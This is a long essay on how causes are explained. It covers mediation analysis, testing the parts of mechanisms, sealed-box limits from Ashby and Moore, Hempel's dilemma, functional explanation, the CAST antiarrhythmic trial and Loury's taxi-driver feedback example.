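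Theorists have been loosening the conditions for the front-door formula, and *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion* (2026) gives a broader set under which it still holds. But researchers have to accept a mediator before they can apply the formula, so they can't use it to show that a proposed mediator is real.

### Direct and indirect effects

Researchers often suspect that a cause works by several routes and want to know how much of the effect each route accounts for. In 2008 the political scientists Ted Brader, Nicholas Valentino and Elizabeth Suhay randomly assigned people to read different news stories about an immigrant. Some stories made readers more anxious and more opposed to immigration. The anxiety may have caused the opposition, or the stories may have changed opinions in another way, perhaps by changing beliefs about what immigration costs.

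Imai, Keele and colleagues (2011), in *Unpacking the Black Box of Causality*, use a simplified version of this experiment to define the quantities involved. Let X be 1 if a person reads the immigration story and 0 if she reads an unrelated one. M(1) and M(0) are how anxious she would be in each case. Y(x, m) is how strongly she would oppose immigration if she had story x and anxiety m. Then

natural indirect effect = Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0))
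natural direct effect = Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0)).

The indirect effect is the change in Y when the story stays the same and her anxiety changes by as much as the story would change it. The direct effect is the change in Y when the story changes but her anxiety stays as it would have been without that change. The two add up to the total effect, Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)). "Natural" means that M takes the value it would have had for that person anyway, rather than one an experimenter picked.

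Both definitions contain Y(1, M(0)), the opinion of someone who has read the story but is exactly as anxious as if she hadn't. Nobody can observe both her anxiety without the story and her opinion after reading it, because she either reads it or doesn't. Researchers handle a similar problem with the total effect by comparing the averages of two randomly chosen groups. That doesn't work for Y(1, M(0)), because neither group reads the story with its anxiety held at the level it would have had without it.

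Testing each link separately seems a sensible alternative. Spencer, Zanna and Fong (2005), in *Establishing a Causal Chain*, recommend a series of experiments when a psychological process is easy to manipulate and to measure. One experiment can randomise X and measure M, and another can randomise M and measure Y. Imai and his co-authors show with an imaginary population that both links can be positive on average while the indirect effect is negative. Applied to ten readers of the immigration story, their numbers come out like this:

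| Readers | Story's effect on anxiety | Anxiety's effect on opposition | Story's effect through anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| 6 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Average | +0.2 | +0.2 | −0.2 |

Anxiety makes six readers more opposed to immigration, but the story doesn't change how anxious they are. The story makes three other readers more anxious, and anxiety makes them less opposed. Two well-run experiments would find that, on average, the story increases anxiety and anxiety increases opposition. Together, these results would suggest that the story increases opposition through anxiety, when on average it reduces opposition that way. Multiplying the effects worked in the front-door example because 0.5 and 0.8 applied to everyone.

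Many psychologists use a quicker method that Reuben Baron and David Kenny popularised in 1986. They regress Y on X, then on X and M together, and take a smaller slope for X in the second regression as a sign that X works through M. The research-methods blog Data Colada describes how this can go wrong in a calculus course where weekly quizzes, assigned at random, raise grades. The analyst wants to know whether the quizzes work by making students study longer. But students who love maths also study longer, and they get better grades for other reasons.

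Some made-up numbers show how bad the error can be. Suppose quizzes add one hour of study and also add one mark by showing students what the exam will be like. Each extra unit of enthusiasm also adds one hour and one mark, but studying itself has no effect on marks. Hours and marks then rise by equal amounts, so adding hours to the regression lowers the slope for quizzes from 1 to 0. The analyst concludes that quizzes raise marks entirely through studying, when none of their effect comes from it.

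A regression can also miss a step that is real. In a simulation in *Topics III*, a set of notes on causal inference, X switches M on in about half the population, and M switches Y on. In the other half, X switches M off, and Y comes on when M is off. X affects Y only through M in every person, yet the regression gives M a slope of zero.

Green, Ha and Bullock (2010), in *Enough Already about “Black Box” Experiments*, answer critics who complain that experiments show effects without explaining them. They argue that the usual statistical methods for studying mediation are flawed, and that even sophisticated experiments can't trace a causal route without strong assumptions. They think tracing one takes an extensive programme of experiments, whereas most social scientists expect one study to be enough.

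Imai's group accepts most of this but considers mechanisms too important to give up on. They call the assumption that a standard experiment needs sequential ignorability. X must be as good as random among people with the same background characteristics, and M must be as good as random among people who also have the same X. Randomly assigning X guarantees the first condition, but no data can confirm the second, so they calculate how large a violation would overturn a result. In the immigration study, a fearful temperament could reverse the sign of the estimated indirect effect if it explained more than about 26 percent of the variation in both anxiety and opinion. This threshold is useful, but researchers still have to find out how much of that variation temperament actually explains.

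They also describe experiments that come closer to the missing state. In a crossover design, researchers observe M without the treatment, then give the same person the treatment while holding M at the value they observed. Some elections approximate this. Sitting politicians may do well partly because strong challengers avoid them. When two newcomers compete and then run against each other again, the winner of the first race faces the same opponent, so any change in the vote should come from the other advantages of holding office. This works only if the first race doesn't otherwise affect the second, which is a strong assumption about voters. The condition is easier to meet with a system that researchers can reset exactly, such as a neural network.

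Green and his colleagues seem right that one study will rarely settle how an effect comes about. The methods of Imai's group are most useful for deciding what the next study should test.

### Testing whether something is a working part

A constitutive explanation needs a different test, because the question is whether a component helps make up what the whole system is doing. In 2007 the philosopher Carl Craver proposed a test called mutual manipulability. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, we have good reason to call something a component if changing it changes the whole, and vice versa.

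The hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, passes the test for being a component of memory for events. People with damage to it struggle to form such memories, and it becomes more active when healthy people form them. Both halves of the test are needed. Liver failure can ruin a person's memory, but the liver fails the test because memorising a list does nothing noticeable to it. Pupils also fail, because although they widen when people memorise digits, widening them with eye drops doesn't improve memory.

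Blood flow in the brain is a harder case. It appears to pass both halves of the test, because it increases in active regions during mental tasks and cutting it off stops the tasks. But the increase doesn't explain how people remember things.

In 2016 Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter argued that the test is incoherent. Their objection uses the same part of Woodward's definition that caused trouble with the jump leads. To test whether the whole affects a part, an intervention on the whole must affect the part only through the whole. But a person's remembering consists partly of activity in her hippocampus. Any change to her remembering is already a change to some of its parts, so nobody can change the remembering first and then see whether the hippocampus changes. Philosophers call an intervention "fat-handed" when it directly changes more than its target, like a thick finger pressing two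 piano keys.

Baumgartner and Gebharter base another test on this failure. If every attempt to change someone's remembering also directly changes her hippocampus, the best explanation may be that one is part of the other. This reasoning resembles the case for the car engine, where the link held for every new way of starting it, and it has the same weakness, because the next experiment might change one without the other.

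Craver, Stuart Glennan and Mark Povich replied in 2021 by changing what the experiments are supposed to show. A psychologist who gives someone a list to memorise changes an input, which causes activity in the hippocampus by ordinary steps. He doesn't act directly on her remembering as a whole. In a matching experiment, a researcher stimulates or disables the hippocampus and measures an output, such as how many words the person recalls. On this view, a component is something that lies causally between the input and the output. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes a diagram of mechanisms adapted from their paper, in which the behaviour of the whole is the relation between its inputs and outputs, and the parts mediate between them.

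This avoids the objection, since neither experiment has to change a whole to affect its parts. But it makes the search for parts another case of X → M → Y, which can fail in the way the ten readers illustrate. If lists activate a region in some people and disabling that region harms recall only in others, both experiments could succeed even though the region carries nothing from list to recall in anyone. The experiments therefore have to match in both people and task.

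The reply does handle blood flow better. The extra blood flow peaks several seconds after neurons become active, and a person can often answer a question before then. The ordinary blood supply keeps the neurons working throughout, but it was there before anyone asked the question.

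## How far inputs and outputs alone can take an explanation

Testing a mediator or a working part requires measuring or changing something between the input and the output. This is often impossible because the system is sealed or opening it would destroy it. Tests from outside can still establish a good deal, and mathematicians know fairly exactly what such tests can't establish.

### Ashby's sealed box

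The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, described a problem that first arose in electrical engineering. An engineer has a sealed box with input and output terminals and must deduce what he can about its contents. In one case, a secret bomb-sight had developed a fault, and somebody had to decide, without opening it, whether to send it for repair or scrap it.

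Ashby then imagines a box that has fallen from a flying saucer. The experimenter keeps a record, or protocol. At 11.18 he does nothing and the box hums at 240 cycles per second. At 11.19 he pushes a switch and the hum rises to 480. Ashby says that everything the experimenter can learn about the box comes from rearranging this record.

Comparing entries in a record of inputs and outputs can reveal that something inside a system is changing. Suppose an observer pulls a 40-centimetre pendulum 30 degrees to one side, releases it and notes its position every quarter of a second. He records 30 degrees, then 10, then 24 degrees on the other side. He then pulls the pendulum to 10 degrees and releases it from there. A quarter of a second later it is still on the same side, at 3 degrees. The same position has led to two different results, so position alone can't determine where the pendulum goes next.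 Speed matters too, and the pendulum was already moving when it reached 10 degrees in the first run but started from rest in the second. If a sealed box reacts in two ways to the same input, then either something inside it was different or the experimenter has overlooked an input, as a chemist might overlook traces of chloride.

But no protocol singles out one set of contents. Claude Shannon had shown that any given behaviour of a relay circuit can come from an unlimited number of different circuits. Ashby adds a more striking pair. One machine is a heavy wheel that somebody turns through a spring, with its rim dipping into a trough of liquid. The other is an electrical circuit with a coil, a resistor and a capacitor. Both obey

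a z″ + b z′ + c z = w,

where w is the input, z is the output, z′ is how fast z changes and z″ is how fast z′ changes. In the first machine, the wheel's inertia fixes a, the drag of the liquid fixes b and the stiffness of the spring fixes c. In the second, the coil, the resistor and the capacitor do the same. If the constants match and somebody covers the middle of both machines, no series of tests can tell them apart, even an infinite one.

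Ashby points out that engineers can predict how a wheel will behave before anyone has built it by assembling an equivalent circuit and reading the answer off a dial. Although the circuit predicts the wheel's behaviour perfectly, it doesn't explain that behaviour, because the circuit's parts, such as its coil, are not parts of the wheel.

### Three boxes with one button

In the same year the American mathematician Edward Moore proved several theorems about what tests can reveal when a machine has only finitely many internal states. A small example contains most of the idea. A box has one button and one lamp. The lamp is off at the start, comes on after one press, goes off after two, and so on. At least three machines could be inside:

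| Machine | Internal states | What a press does | Lamp after 1,000 presses | Lamp after 1,001 presses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity machine | 2 | Switches between "even" and "odd" | Off | On |
| Ring | 4 | Moves one place round a ring of four | Off | On |
| Counter | 1,001 | Adds one to a count that sticks at 1,000 | Off | Off |

The lamp is on when the parity machine is in its "odd" state, when the ring is in its second or fourth place, and when the counter holds an odd number.

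The parity machine and the ring always give the same outputs as long as nothing breaks. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture describes a similar pair, with two states and five, as not different "in any practical sense", since an engineer can use whichever is simpler. But a fault can make their outputs differ. Suppose the ring has four relays, with wires to the lamp from the second and fourth. If the fourth relay's wire snaps, the lamp comes on after one, five and nine presses, but not after three or seven. If a parity machine has a single wire to the lamp and that wire snaps, the lamp never comes on. The two mechanisms therefore give different explanations of the lamp's behavior, and a repairer would care which one she had.

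The counter passes every test of up to 1,000 presses and fails on the next press. A longer test would expose it, but a counter that sticks at a million would pass that test too. Moore proved that for any machine and any finite test, there is another machine that would give the same results in that test but that some further test could distinguish from the first.

If the tester knows that the box has at most n states, and the lamp has alternated correctly through n presses, she can conclude that it will alternate for ever. Counting the start, she has seen the box at n + 1 moments, so it must have been in the same state at two of them. From the second of these moments onwards, the box can only repeat what it did after the first. The lamp was the same at both moments, so they are an even number of presses apart, and the lamp keeps alternating correctly each time the stretch between them repeats.

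She could get such a limit by learning just a little about the inside of the box. A relay is either open or closed, so nine relays have at most 2⁹, or 512, states between them. If she knows that the box contains nine relays and nothing else that changes, 512 presses are enough to settle the question, but without that knowledge even a million are not.

With more buttons, even a limit on the number of states may not help much in practice. Yannakakis, in *Testing, Optimization, and Games*, gives Moore's example of a combination lock that returns to its starting state after a wrong press. A lock with d buttons and n states has dⁿ⁻¹ possible combinations, or a million with ten buttons and seven states. Testing can also become impractical when the tester knows the machine's design, because the machine may have states that the design doesn't include. Allowing for k extra states can make the test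 longer by a factor of dᵏ, so three extra states in a ten-button machine could make the test a thousand times longer.

A test can also destroy the information the tester wants. Suppose a device is in condition A, B or C. Its left button lights a lamp only in condition A, its right button lights the lamp only in condition B, and any press ruins the device. One press can distinguish any two of the conditions, but no press is sure to identify which of the three the device was in. If the left button doesn't light the lamp, the device was in B or C, and it is too late to try the right button. Moore proved that some machines are like this. Ashby mentions enemy mines, which may explode when someone investigates them, and animals that learn during an experiment and can't return to their untrained state. A psychologist avoids this problem by using another animal of the same species, which assumes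 that the two are alike inside.

Tests from the outside can thus establish a minimum number of internal states, but not a maximum. Anyone who has pressed the button 1,000 times will guess that the box contains the parity machine, because a machine that sticks at exactly 1,000 seems contrived. That guess is sensible, but it rests on experience of what people put in boxes rather than on the protocol.

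### Skinner's glass of water

Some scientists can accept all of this and still say they never needed to know what is inside the system. The psychologist B. F. Skinner gave the best-known argument for that view. In *The Possibility of a Science of Human Behavior*, the opening part of a textbook, Skinner (1953) asks what makes a person drink a glass of water. Sweating, eating salty food, losing blood and going without water all make drinking more likely. He describes a chain of three links: something done to the person from outside, such as depriving them of water; an inner condition, thirst; and the drinking.

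If deprivation reliably produces thirst and thirst reliably produces drinking, then deprivation reliably produces drinking. Let D be hours without water, T thirst and B the amount drunk. If T = g(D) and B = h(T), then B = h(g(D)), which doesn't contain T. A scientist can therefore study how drinking depends on deprivation without measuring thirst. Information about thirst, in Skinner's words, "may throw light upon this relationship but can in no way alter it".

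He also objects to how people use the middle link. If they judge that an animal is thirsty because it drinks, then thirst can't explain the drinking. If they judge it from the hours without water, they still need to know the animal's history, so inferring thirst doesn't reduce the information they need. This objection is sound and applies to any filler word that only restates the observation.

Skinner does not deny that inner states exist. He calls the second link a "preferred type of variable" because it is a present condition, and someone who could measure it independently could predict the drinking without knowing the past. He objects that in 1953 hardly anyone could measure it and nobody could change it directly. Neuroscientists can now change it directly. In 2015, Yuki Oka and colleagues switched on a particular group of neurons in mice that had drunk their fill, and the mice began drinking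 again within seconds.

His answer was that such discoveries would increase our control over behaviour, but parents, farmers and employers would still work through the first link, so someone would still have to study it. That seems fair, but in 1959 the psychologist Neal Miller raised a more serious difficulty, which appears when there are several inputs and several outputs. Suppose four treatments make a rat thirsty, and a researcher records five responses: how much it drinks, how soon it starts, how often it presses a lever for water, how much bitterness it tolerates in the water and how far it will run to get some. Without a middle link, she has to establish 4 × 5 = 20 relations, but if all the treatments act through a single state of thirst, she has to establish only 4 + 5 = 9.

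Assuming a single state also commits her to a prediction that the list of 20 relations does not contain. Two treatments that make a rat equally thirsty by one measure should make it equally thirsty by the other four. Physiologists found that this kind of prediction fails. Salt draws water out of the cells, while bleeding reduces the volume of the blood and removes both salt and water. Rats that have lost blood volume want salt as well as water. There are at least two states where Skinner's diagram has one, and the failure of the prediction drawn from a single state helped to reveal this.

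### The theoretician's dilemma

Hempel, the main defender of the covering-law model, saw that an argument like Skinner's threatens everything in science that nobody can observe directly, from atoms to the unconscious. In *The Theoretician's Dilemma* (1958), he begins with the rule that wood floats on water and iron sinks. The rule refers only to observable things, but it has exceptions, since some heavy woods sink and a hollow iron ball can float. It also doesn't cover other materials or other liquids. A better rule is that a solid floats on a liquid if its specific gravity, its weight divided by its volume, is less than the liquid's.

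Hempel treats specific gravity as a theoretical notion for the sake of illustration, but "weight divided by volume" can replace the term wherever it appears. If all theoretical terms were like that, science could do without them. Mapping Ignorance's *On theory and observation (1)* (2022) quotes Hempel's dilemma, which concludes that theoretical terms are unnecessary whether or not they serve their purpose of connecting observations. If they don't serve it, nobody needs them, and if they do, a law that connects the observations directly could replace the whole chain that runs through them.

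In 1953 the logician William Craig published a theorem that seemed to guarantee that scientific theories could do without theoretical terms. He showed how to turn a theory in formal notation into another that uses only observational terms and has exactly the same observational consequences. The construction is not much use to a working scientist, because it encodes those consequences one after another as axioms, usually infinitely many, and needs the original theory to generate them.

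Hempel's main reply was that theories do more than let people deduce one observation from another. Suppose "white phosphorus" is a theoretical term, and the theory says that white phosphorus smells of garlic; dissolves in turpentine, in vegetable oil and in ether; burns the skin; and catches fire at 30°C. A chemist can deduce each of these properties from the fact that something is white phosphorus, but can't deduce one property from another, because something else might smell of garlic. Craig's replacement for this theory is therefore empty. But a chemist who finds a lump with the first five properties has good reason to think that it is white phosphorus, and so to expect it to catch fire at 30°C.

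The chemist could perhaps manage with the rule that lumps with those five properties usually catch fire at 30°C, which mentions only observable things. But she would have to watch such lumps burn to learn that rule, whereas the theory lets her combine evidence from different samples, one that somebody dissolved and another that somebody set alight. Philosophers argued for years afterwards about whether such inferences strictly require theoretical terms. The rule suggests that in principle they may not, but the chemist still has a practical reason to keep the term.

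The dilemma also depends on a sharp division between observational and theoretical vocabulary. Lutz reports in *On Hempel on Hempel* that Hempel later called the standard picture of theories "misleading in several respects" and named this article as one where he had relied on it. The division is particularly awkward for mechanisms, because things move from the theoretical side to the observational side when scientists learn to measure them, as prostaglandins did. Once a laboratory can measure the middle of a chain, an explanation that leaves it out discards data.

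### Cohen and Elster on explaining by benefits

In *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978), the philosopher G. A. Cohen defended Marx's claim that societies have the property relations they have because those relations help production grow. The growth comes later than the property relations, and nobody had shown how it keeps them in place. Cohen's defense therefore required that people can explain something before they know the step between cause and effect.

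Cohen's solution is that the later benefit does not do the explaining. The explanation cites a fact that already holds beforehand, namely that the feature would bring the benefit. With E for the feature and F for the benefit, it relies on a "consequence law":

if it is true that E would bring about F, then E comes about.

Suppose larger factories would make shoes more cheaply. If industries in that position regularly end up with larger factories and other industries don't, then the savings help to explain the size. Cohen thought we could reasonably accept this explanation before finding out whether managers planned for the savings, small firms went bankrupt, or something else happened. His precedent was biology before Darwin. Naturalists had good reason to believe that birds have hollow bones because such bones help them fly, although they couldn't correctly explain how a trait's usefulness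 could produce it.

Elster disagreed, in several articles and his 1983 book. On his definition, a benefit explains a pattern of behaviour only if the people involved neither intend the benefit nor recognise its source, and the benefit sustains the behaviour through a feedback loop. A firm's rule of thumb for setting prices could qualify. The rule raises profits, the profits allow the firm to grow, and the larger firm applies the rule to more sales, though nobody there knows why it is doing well. Elster allowed biologists to assume such a loop without demonstrating it each time, because natural selection is a general process that supplies one. He saw no equally general process in social life, so he wanted social scientists to show the loop in each case.

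His reason was that a consequence law can be true merely because of a common cause. Suppose villagers usually have a rain dance where dancing would bring them closer together. This law could hold even if the unity did nothing to start the dance or keep it going. People in small villages might grow closer through any shared activity, and the travellers who taught the dance might have visited only small villages.

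Cohen replied that this problem affects every causal generalisation and that researchers can deal with it in the usual way, in this case by comparing villages of the same size. He agreed that some mechanism always exists and that finding it improves the explanation, but denied that we must know the mechanism before we can give the explanation.

An example in Darwin's *Origin of Species* supports both Elster and Cohen. The skull bones of a newborn mammal have gaps between them, which let the head change shape during birth, and some writers had taken this to be the reason for the gaps. Darwin pointed out that young birds and reptiles have them too, although they only have to get out of a broken egg. As Elster would expect, the benefit was real but did not explain why the gaps first arose. But Darwin exposed the mistake by comparing species, the kind of evidence Cohen had in mind. Cohen seems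 to be right that comparisons can support such an explanation before anyone knows the loop. His argument is harder to apply to history, because there are few societies to compare and none that differ only in their property relations.

### Explanation by invariance

In *Making Things Happen* (2003), the philosopher James Woodward gave a more general defence of explaining without the middle steps. He argued that we explain an outcome by showing how it would have been different if something else had been different. An input-output relation can do this if it is invariant, meaning that it still holds under at least some interventions on the input.

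The gas law meets Woodward's condition. If somebody warms a balloon from 17°C to 46°C, its absolute temperature rises by a tenth, from 290 to 319 kelvin, and at constant pressure its volume also rises by a tenth. The barometer rule fails the condition, and so does the derivation of a flagpole's height from its shadow, because shortening the shadow with a lamp doesn't change the pole's height. Woodward's condition therefore excludes the false explanations that the covering-law model allowed, without requiring an explanation to identify a system's parts.

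Invariance comes in degrees. A spring stretches in proportion to the weight on it only until the weight is too great. The gas law becomes inaccurate at high pressure, when the molecules are close enough for their size and mutual attraction to matter. A mechanist would say that the input-output account lacks this explanation. An engineer can find the limits by trying higher and higher pressures, but the molecular account gives her a reason to expect them before she tries.

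Mechanisms still matter on Woodward's view, and he thinks each step in one is itself a relation that holds under intervention. His view answers Elster's demand when the question is etiological, but it does not answer a constitutive question. "She warmed it by 29 degrees" explains why the balloon grew by a tenth, and that explanation would have been just as correct before anyone believed in molecules.

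### The heart drugs that did what they should

Medicine is a good test of both kinds of evidence, because doctors use both and can count the deaths that follow. After a heart attack, many patients have extra beats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. Patients with many extra beats are more likely to die suddenly. As *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* (2021) recounts, the extra beats were a plausible cause of these deaths because they can turn into ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart muscle quivers and pumps almost no blood. Several drugs suppressed the extra beats, so doctors expected the drugs to save lives.

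The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, began in 1987 to find out whether they did. As *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (2026) describes, it enrolled people who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and who had at least six extra beats an hour on a portable recorder. Each patient first tried the drugs, and went on to the main comparison only if one of them suppressed most of the extra beats. Chance then decided whether the patient received that drug or a placebo. The investigators stopped giving two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, after an average of ten months. In the final report, in 1991, Debra Echt and her colleagues counted these deaths:

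| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from irregular heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other deaths from heart disease | 17 | 5 |
| Deaths from other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

That is about one extra death for every 21 patients who took a drug. The third drug, moricizine, was tested further in a second trial. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* (2024) reports that the investigators also stopped that trial early, because more patients died on moricizine even though it suppressed their extra beats.

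The drugs were expected to reduce extra beats, and fewer extra beats were expected to mean fewer deaths. The investigators had confirmed the first step in every patient. The second rested on the observation that extra beats and sudden deaths go together, and on a proposed explanation involving fibrillation. Nobody had shown that removing the beats prevents the deaths. The beats may have been partly a sign of damaged muscle, as a low barometer is a sign of a storm. The drugs could also affect the risk of death in another way, because they slow the electrical signal that spreads through the heart. In muscle with scars or a poor blood supply, a slow signal can circle back and set off the same muscle again.

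CAST has become the standard example for philosophers, such as Jeremy Howick, who rank trials above reasoning from mechanisms. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* also presents Bennett Holman's objection that the case gives no sufficient ground for preferring statistics to mechanisms once we take the drug companies' influence into account. According to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*, safety data from 1980 and 1985 had already linked flecainide to dangerous rhythms, particularly in people with heart disease. Evidence about how the drug acts was therefore available both for and against using it, and doctors had acted on the evidence in its favor.

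Still, only the trial could show which effect was larger. Mechanistic reasoning has also led doctors to withhold a helpful drug. Beta-blockers weaken the heart's contraction, so for years doctors kept them from patients with heart failure, whose hearts already pump too weakly. *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages for Safety Pharmacology?* (2017) lists the widespread use of beta-blockers in heart failure among the changes that unexpected trial results brought about. A large trial published in 1999 found that 11.8 percent of patients on the beta-blocker bisoprolol died, compared with 17.3 percent of those on placebo.

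The mechanism sketch that failed in CAST had a gap in its most important step. The trial is a strong argument against treating patients on the basis of a sketch, but a weaker one against relying on mechanisms that people have tested link by link. Even those can miss a second causal route.

### Patients whom the trial did not include

A trial measures an average effect in the people who took part, at the doses and with the other treatments of the time. CAST's patients were unusual in ways that *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* (2025) describes. About eight in ten joined soon after a heart attack. Only 19 percent had had a blocked artery opened from inside, and another 19 percent had had bypass surgery, both of which restore blood flow to the heart muscle. Guidelines nevertheless came to advise against flecainide in nearly every kind of structural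 heart disease, including in people with thickened hearts who have never had a heart attack, without trials in those patients.

An average effect can be accurate for the patients in a trial and still mislead when applied to other patients. Suppose a drug causes 6 extra deaths per 100 people whose hearts have a poor blood supply, and prevents 2 deaths per 100 people whose hearts have a good one. In a trial where 80 percent of patients have a poor supply, the drug causes 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 2 = 4.4 extra deaths per 100. In a clinic where only 20 percent do, the result is 0.2 × 6 − 0.8 × 2 = −0.4, so the drug saves lives overall.

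Investigators could compare subgroups, but patients differ in thousands of ways, and knowing the mechanism helps investigators choose which differences to examine. The philosopher Daniel Steel gives the example of aflatoxin, a poison from mould that causes liver cancer in rats but hardly at all in mice. Toxicologists who wanted to know which animal was the better guide to people looked at how the liver processes the poison. Mice have an enzyme that disposes of its dangerous form very efficiently, while people, like rats, dispose of it much less well. The toxicologists could compare the species without giving aflatoxin to human volunteers, because they only had to examine the stage at which the species were likely to differ.

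*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* and *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* make a similar argument. If the drug killed people in CAST because of scars and a poor blood supply, it may be safe in patients who have neither. This hypothesis is reasonable, but so was the one that CAST refuted. After CAST, researchers excluded many patients with structural heart disease from trials of such drugs, so evidence that could settle the question has been slow to appear.

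### The Russo-Williamson thesis

In 2007 the philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued that establishing a causal claim in the health sciences normally requires evidence both that the cause makes a difference to the effect and that a mechanism connects the two. CAST illustrates what happens when researchers rely on a mechanism without evidence that the cause makes a difference.

A trial of prayer illustrates why causal claims need evidence about mechanisms as well as statistics. In 2001 the physician Leonard Leibovici reported a randomised trial of prayer for 3,393 patients with bloodstream infections. The patients who were prayed for had shorter fevers and hospital stays, and both differences were statistically significant. But the prayers took place between four and ten years after the patients had been in hospital. Hardly anyone would conclude from those figures that the prayers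 shortened the fevers, because people are confident that no mechanism could work backwards in time.

Critics reply that ordinary caution about weak statistics would work just as well here. Both differences were modest, and a surprising claim needs much stronger evidence than an ordinary one. They also point to treatments that doctors rightly accepted without knowing the mechanism. Aspirin had relieved pain for some seventy years before Vane's experiment, and it would be odd to deny that this effect was already established.

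The case of Ignaz Semmelweis is more troubling for Russo and Williamson's thesis. In 1847 he made the doctors at a Vienna maternity clinic wash their hands in a chlorine solution. Deaths among the mothers fell from 11.4 percent in 1846 to 1.3 percent in 1848. Many of his colleagues rejected his conclusion, partly because he couldn't offer a mechanism they found believable. The germ theory of disease came decades later. The thesis describes how those doctors behaved rather well, but as a rule for how doctors ought to behave, it seems to support their mistaken rejection of his conclusion.

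Defenders of the thesis reply that it requires only evidence that some mechanism exists, not a description of its steps. Semmelweis had such evidence, since a friend of his had died of a very similar illness after a knife cut him during an autopsy. This reply also reconciles the thesis with the aspirin case, but it weakens the thesis. A large, well-run trial with a clear result is itself evidence that some mechanism exists, because chance and bias are unlikely to have produced the result. If the trial counts as the required evidence of a mechanism, the second requirement adds nothing whenever such a trial is available.

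The requirement for a mechanism is useful where trials are impossible, as with smoking, and where a doctor's patients differ from those in the trial. In the second case, the doctor needs to know which mechanism is at work to judge whether it would act the same way in these patients. For flecainide, researchers can use its mechanism to identify the people worth studying next, those with thickened hearts and a good blood supply, but they would need a trial to show whether these people live longer on the drug.

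## Reasons as steps: explaining action by beliefs and goals

The steps from a heart drug to a patient's death or survival are all causal. Elster's definition of a mechanism also allows intentional links, which explain an action by the person's beliefs and goals. Most explanations of what people do rely heavily on such links.

### From a wish to an action

A man on a city street wants to reach the airport by six. He believes that a taxi will get him there in time and that the bus won't, so he decides to take a taxi and raises his arm. His choice depends on both the desire and the belief. If he had thought the bus was faster, he would have gone to the bus stop to satisfy the same desire. His belief about taxis would have made no difference if he had not wanted to go anywhere.

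The explanation can also go back a step further, because the man may have got his belief from a timetable. Elster calls an action rational only if it is the best way to satisfy the person's desires given their beliefs, the beliefs fit the evidence, and the person has gathered a sensible amount of evidence. An action can have an intentional explanation without meeting all three conditions. If the man misread the timetable, his mistaken belief still explains why he hailed a taxi.

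The man raises his arm because he now wants to be at the airport at six. His arrival, which lies in the future and may never happen, does not cause the action. Elster complains that explanations by beneficial effects leave out the step from benefit to behavior. Intentional explanations include that step, because the person foresees the benefit and acts to get it.

### Loury's taxi drivers

Intentional links can also connect many people and produce a result that none of them wants. In *The Anatomy of Racial Inequality*, the economist Glenn Loury describes taxi drivers who are reluctant to stop for young black men because they fear robbery. *The Scylla and Charybdis of Analytical Sociology* (Olsson-Yaouzis 2013) sets out the example as a chain of beliefs and desires. At the start, robbers make up 2 percent of both the young black men and the other young men who might take a taxi. Some drivers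 falsely believe that the share is higher among the black men, and they drive past them because they don't want to be robbed.

Young black men now have to wait longer for a taxi. Many who only want a ride give up and take the bus. Loury suggests that a man who intends to rob the driver minds the wait less, so robbers are less likely to give up. Robbers therefore make up a larger share of the young black men still hailing taxis. Drivers notice, more of them refuse to stop, and the wait grows again.

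In a made-up example, a city has 10,000 young black men who might take a taxi. An empty taxi passes every five minutes on average, so if only half the drivers will stop for them, the average wait is ten minutes.

| Drivers who refuse | Average wait | Honest men still hailing | Robbers still hailing | Robbers' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 minutes | 9,800 | 200 | 2.0% |
| 1 in 4 | 7 minutes | 9,000 | 198 | 2.2% |
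| 1 in 2 | 10 minutes | 6,500 | 190 | 2.8% |
| 9 in 10 | 50 minutes | 500 | 100 | 16.7% |

Among other young men, who wait five minutes throughout, the share stays at 2 percent. By the last row, drivers are correct if they believe that a young black man hailing a taxi is more likely to rob them than another young man hailing one. But the belief that black men in general are more likely to be robbers is still false, since only 200 of the 10,000, or 2 percent, are robbers.

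Loury mainly worries that people confuse these two beliefs. They see accurate figures and attribute them to the group's character, when the drivers' own refusals produced the difference. He thinks the same could happen with loans. Black borrowers might default more often because lenders, expecting them to default, refuse to lend them more in a crisis.

The least certain step is the assumption that honest men give up waiting sooner than robbers do. If both gave up at the same rate, the robbers' share would stay at 2 percent however long the wait became, and if robbers were quicker to look for victims elsewhere, it would fall. Loury says only that his assumption is plausible. In Olsson-Yaouzis's version, the process continues until the vast majority of young black men taking taxis are robbers, but that requires nearly all the honest ones to give up. In the table, five in six of those still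 hailing are honest.

A record of passengers and robberies would show that race predicts robbery, but not why. Loury's chain of reasons also predicts that if drivers had to accept each passenger before seeing him, the waits would even out, honest men would start taking taxis again, and the difference in robbery rates should fade.

### Are reasons causes?

Suppose a driver at the end of a long shift passes a young black man. The driver is afraid of robbery, and he also wants to get home. Either would be a reason to drive on, but perhaps only the wish to get home moved him. In that case "He drove on because he was afraid" is false, even though he was afraid and did drive on. The American philosopher Donald Davidson argued in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963) that someone who has a reason to act acts for that reason only if it also causes the act.

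Many philosophers at the time thought that reasons justify actions but don't cause them. On their view, giving a reason shows what made an action sensible, as when a chess commentator explains a move by pointing out the threat it counters. But both of the driver's reasons make his action sensible, so we can't tell from that which one he acted on.

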